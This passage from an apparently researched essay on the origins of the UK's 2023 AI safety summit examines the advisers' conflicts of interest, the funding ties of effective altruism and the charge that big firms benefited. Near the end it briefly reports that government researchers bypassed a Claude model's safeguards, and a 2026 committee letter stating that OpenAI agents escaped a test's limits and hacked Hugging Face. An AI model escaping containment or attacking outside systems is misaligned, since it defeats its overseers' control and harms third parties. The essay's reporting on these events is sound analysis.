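The company heads have the strongest claim to have persuaded Sunak, mainly because he credits them himself. But their warning can't explain everything. If Dunn is right, OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken the same message to the White House, and the Americans did not convene world leaders in response, so something about Britain or its prime minister made the difference. The companies also disagreed with each other. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

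Britain's position helps explain why Sunak responded with a summit. Dunn argues that he had "no choice" but to make Britain a convener, because the country had let Google buy DeepMind and had no foundation models of its own, but this overstates the case a little, since he could have done nothing or tried to pass a law. Ritchie and colleagues argue more carefully that Britain has few other ways to matter, because it lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Brexit had added to Britain's ambition. In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible for digital policy, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation".

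Sunak took that ambition to Washington in June 2023. On the day the summit was announced, Sanchez Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that Sunak had hoped to persuade Biden that Britain should lead on global guidelines, apparently with limited success. Sunak remembers the visit more happily. He recalls that Biden agreed Britain was a great place for the first summit and promised to send the vice president. Both accounts can be true, because hosting a summit is a much smaller request than leading global regulation.

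Britain's search for a role after Brexit, however, could have led to a summit on almost any aspect of AI, and the Lords had wanted one on ethics. The warnings from scientists and company heads explain the focus on extreme risks better than Brexit does.

Sanchez Graells thought that public claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action, a reasonable reading at the time because ministers had cited the extinction statement to justify the summit. But if Sunak made his decision on 25 May, as he now says, the statement came too late to prompt it, since it was published on 30 May. It would still have been very useful to him, because he could then point to hundreds of experts in support of a summit that might otherwise have looked like one prime minister's eccentric project. The earlier warnings, including the pause letter and Hinton's meeting with Burghart, came early enough to have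 affected the decision, but no insider has singled them out.

Sunak's own interest in technology explains why he listened and why he pushed past his officials. He had studied at Stanford and worked in California. He told Elliott that a prime minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system, and AI was evidently one of his. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments called him "the driving force" behind the summit, though it was assessing a job application and had no reason to investigate who else was involved. His interest does not explain the timing, because he was just as keen on technology in March, when his government's white paper barely mentioned existential risk.

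On this evidence, de Zoete has the strongest claim of the advisers to have persuaded Sunak. A prime minister has very little time, so the person who chooses his visitors has some say in what he worries about. If de Zoete arranged the briefings, he shares some of the influence that Sunak attributes to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Clifford knew the same people and had the access to arrange briefings too, but no witness has yet said that he did.

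## Investigations of the advisers' interests and networks

Some of the company heads who warned Sunak in May 2023 had financial ties to people who were advising him or soon would be. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had invested in Matt Clifford's firm, and Ian Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic. The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism on democracy and disinformation, published an investigation of the Taskforce's members in late October, just before the summit. Byline Times ran a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

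Both are campaigning journalism. The Citizens called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest", and Byline Times warned of a "neoliberal digital future". Their main facts about Clifford's investors hold up against his company's own records. Their conclusions go further than their facts, mainly because they ran together three claims that need different evidence:

- **An adviser had a financial interest.** A register of interests or a company announcement can establish this.
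- **An adviser belonged to a network with shared beliefs.** This needs the adviser's own writings, or a record of jobs and grants. A grant alone proves little about what somebody believes.
- **The interest or the belief changed a decision.** This needs a witness, or a decision that would probably have gone differently under another adviser.

### Clifford's investors and investments

The Citizens reported that Entrepreneur First, the firm Clifford co-founded, raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. The firm's press release, *Alliance of Tech Founders Line up to Invest in the Next Generation* (29 June 2022), confirms the round, at $158 million, and names both men among 16 backers. UKTN's *Entrepreneur First raises £130m from founders of Monzo, Stripe and DeepMind* (2022) put the sum at £129.9 million. The firm did not publish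 individual amounts, so the two men's share could be large or small.

The Citizens, citing a Business Insider article, said they had also invested in 2017. That round is harder to check. AlphaGrowth's *Entrepreneur First company*, a commercial database page, dates it to 12 September 2017 and gives a total of $12.4 million from nine investors.

Hassabis's investment in Clifford's firm did not let Clifford profit from DeepMind's success, as owning part of DeepMind would have, but it did give him a reason to stay on good terms with Hassabis. The 2022 investments went into the firm itself, not into a separate fund, so the shareholders Clifford mentioned to MPs presumably included Hassabis and Suleyman.

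Nobody has shown that DeepMind got anything in return. The government sought access to DeepMind's models and tested them, as it did with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, since a favour could have been a private conversation about the summit's agenda.

The UK government's register of Clifford's interests lists about 40 direct shareholdings. They include stakes in Faculty, a British AI company that works for the government, and Helsing, which makes AI for the military. None are in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Clifford had also invested in Plural Platform, apparently a fund of Hogarth's firm, and owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs. The Citizens did not mention these links between the two advisers. The register gives no purchase dates, so the links may not have existed in 2023.

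It also mentions a relative of Clifford's who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had worked in DSIT on secondment. (The same centre published the history by Ritchie and colleagues.)

### Hogarth's shares and the terms of his appointment

Hogarth had the more direct conflict of interest, because he owned part of a company whose models the Taskforce was going to test. When the UK government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. It did not name the companies.

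In the register it eventually published, the UK government listed four of Hogarth's investments as directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although officials thought it was outside the scope. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value at the time of sale, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including his own decisions.

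He also had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and could not share what he learned in office with outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, but agreed to take no part in its investment decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope.

These terms were fairly strict, but the government was much less strict about informing the public. On 22 September 2023, ten days after Hogarth gave evidence to a Lords committee, its chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to ask DSIT how it was handling his conflicts of interest. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that the statement was too commercially sensitive to publish (Munby (2023)). She wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests that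 the work was unfinished four months after he started.

The UK government first published Hogarth's register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. It has not disclosed what the shares were worth or when he sold them.

His shares do not explain his views well. The slower race he had called for in his essay would have hurt Anthropic and Stability AI, though it might have helped Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems. An investor trying to raise the value of his AI shares would probably not have warned that the industry's most ambitious products might destroy humanity.

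### What DSIT would not tell reporters

The Frontier AI Taskforce promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times asked DSIT what this meant in practice, and whether Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he had worked until 2021. DSIT did not answer either question or a general request for comment. That was bad practice, because Christiano was advising a body that would examine OpenAI's models, but its failure to answer is not evidence that he still had shares.

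The department was equally slow with Clifford. It published his interests on 10 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, in reply to a freedom of information request. DSIT's *Response* (2024) withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data, so outsiders cannot tell a trivial stake from one that might affect his judgement. By February 2025 the register included detailed conditions for his later post as AI opportunities adviser, but none for his work on the summit.

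Under those conditions Clifford had to try to sell his Faculty shares, at no more than their value when he signed the agreement. By February 2025 the UK government had recorded that he had done so. Faculty had started work on a government contract a year earlier. In Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025), a minister says that officials ran the procurement and ministers were not involved.

In January 2025, the campaigning newsletter Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* that the published register omitted Clifford's place on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million AI investment fund. Clifford said that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings. He had apparently told DSIT about it, and the department had left it out. Two months later, the newsletter used a list released under freedom of information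 law to show in *Revealed* that Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies.

Clifford joined the Hakluyt board in June 2024, so that omission is not relevant to Sunak's 2023 decisions. It does support the complaint that DSIT told the public too little.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some of them give priority to preventing human extinction, because it would also mean that future generations never exist. "Earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money, is only one of the movement's ideas, although Byline Times described the movement as centred on it. The movement's reputation suffered in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known supporters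 and was later convicted of fraud.

Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation close to the movement. The Daily Beast, which is hostile to it, describes it as the charity of the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and a key funder of "AI doomerism". The Citizens and Byline Times reported these payments to people connected with the Taskforce, or to their organisations:

| Person | Payment | Amount and date |
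|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, adviser | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, while he advised the first and worked for the second | $30 million, 2017 |
| Paul Christiano | An FTX fund to Ought, a non-profit on whose board he sat | $5 million, 2022 |
| David Krueger, researcher | Five grants from funders linked to effective altruism | $2.34 million, dates not given |
| David Krueger | Open Philanthropy to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute, with Krueger's help | $2.4 million, date not given |
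| Yoshua Bengio, adviser | Google to Mila | $10 million (probably Canadian) in three awards, from 2016, 2020 and 2022 |

The Citizens documented some of these figures better than others. It cited Open Philanthropy's page for the OpenAI grant, which discloses that Christiano was then living with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. It cited Mila's announcements for the Google money. It listed the five amounts for Krueger, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, but cited no records from the funders. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the total, which is probably misleading, because research grants usually pay for staff and computers.

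Christiano's membership of the network is well established, and he had written in support of effective altruism. Krueger had been a mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers service associated with the movement. Google's funding of Mila is a tie to a large company, not to the movement. Neither publication offered evidence that Clifford or Hogarth was an effective altruist.

The Citizens' best point concerns the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded. Its evaluations team became one of the Taskforce's first partners while he sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and the government should have explained whether he took part in that choice. The partnership has an innocent explanation, since the team was one of very few that had ever tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Effective altruist funders had also paid for much of the research on extreme risks, so almost any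 team of experts would have included people they had funded.

The Citizens also claimed that big technology companies and effective altruism together explained why existential risk was on the summit's agenda. But ministers had already tied the summit to extinction risk in June, three months before the Taskforce presented its advisory board and researchers. The people The Citizens investigated could therefore have influenced the demonstrations at Bletchley, but not the original decision to hold a summit on safety. If effective altruism influenced Sunak earlier, it did so through other people.

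David Sacks, a venture capitalist who favours very little regulation of AI, later attacked Open Philanthropy from the opposite side, accusing it of paying for a global campaign of fear about "Godlike" AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. The polls cannot settle the dispute, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much Open Philanthropy spends in them.

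### Did fear of extinction serve the large companies?

The Citizens argued that the companies gained from talk of extinction in two ways. It said that ministers had limited time, and that if they spent it on a distant catastrophe, they would do less about biased algorithms, monopolies and disinformation, for which large technology companies were already responsible. And if ministers did act on the distant danger, they might impose requirements that rich companies could meet and small rivals couldn't, which The Citizens called "pulling up the drawbridge".

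AlgorithmWatch (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, makes a related but more cautious criticism. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the only concern. It argues that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

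In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found the government too focused on a narrow view of safety and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. Its remedy differed from that of The Citizens. It wanted ministers to promote the opportunities of AI more, as well as deal with near-term risks.

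The claim about diversion holds only if ministers would otherwise have made rules on present harms, and there is little sign that they would have. The March 2023 white paper, which came before the extinction statement and all the advisers' appointments, already left such harms to existing regulators. The summit may still have helped ministers resist later demands for such rules, because they could point to it as proof that they were acting.

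The argument that talk of extinction produced rules that kept rivals out fits Britain badly. Sunak's government created no licence or compulsory test, so new companies faced no new legal barrier. The argument also holds that talk of extinction prevented rules, and both claims can be true only if they refer to different rules.

Several facts count against the idea that the companies wanted what they got. The government asked for their model weights, and its researchers later reported publicly that they could bypass one Claude model's safeguards. Dunn reported that Nick Clegg of Meta complained about the focus on safety, and Sacks evidently thought fear of AI was bad for the industry. A focus on ordinary consumer harms might still have been worse for the companies.

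The Tony Blair Institute is another example that only partly supports the critics. Dunn writes that its main funder is the foundation of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing services. The institute's 2023 report called for much more public spending on computing, which would have suited Oracle. But it also suggested that companies might have to let a state laboratory test their most capable models, and the government never took the power to require this.

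The strongest evidence for the critics is that everything the companies agreed to was voluntary. This was still true in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. She wrote in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that in July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

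In the same letter she said that Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA alongside his new job at Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest". According to McDonald, officials had known of the job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA was also a customer of the company. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers to publish the assessment behind the safeguards.

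A job in 2026 could have influenced a decision in 2023 only if Clifford had some reason to expect it, and The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of anything improper. A broader worry is that advisers and ministers may be lenient with an industry where they might later want to work. Sunak's case is similar. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments found no decision of his specific to Anthropic, but accepted that his government's policies "could be seen as beneficial" to such a company.

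In May 2026 a minister praised the AI Security Institute in Parliament as one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. Four months later Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model to test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported the refusal on 9 September, a week after the company had announced Clifford's appointment, but there is no sign that he was involved. The refusal suggests that companies do not always see state testing as a benefit to themselves, which counts against the critics. But no British law required Anthropic to hand over the model, and the critics had complained about this lack of a legal obligation.
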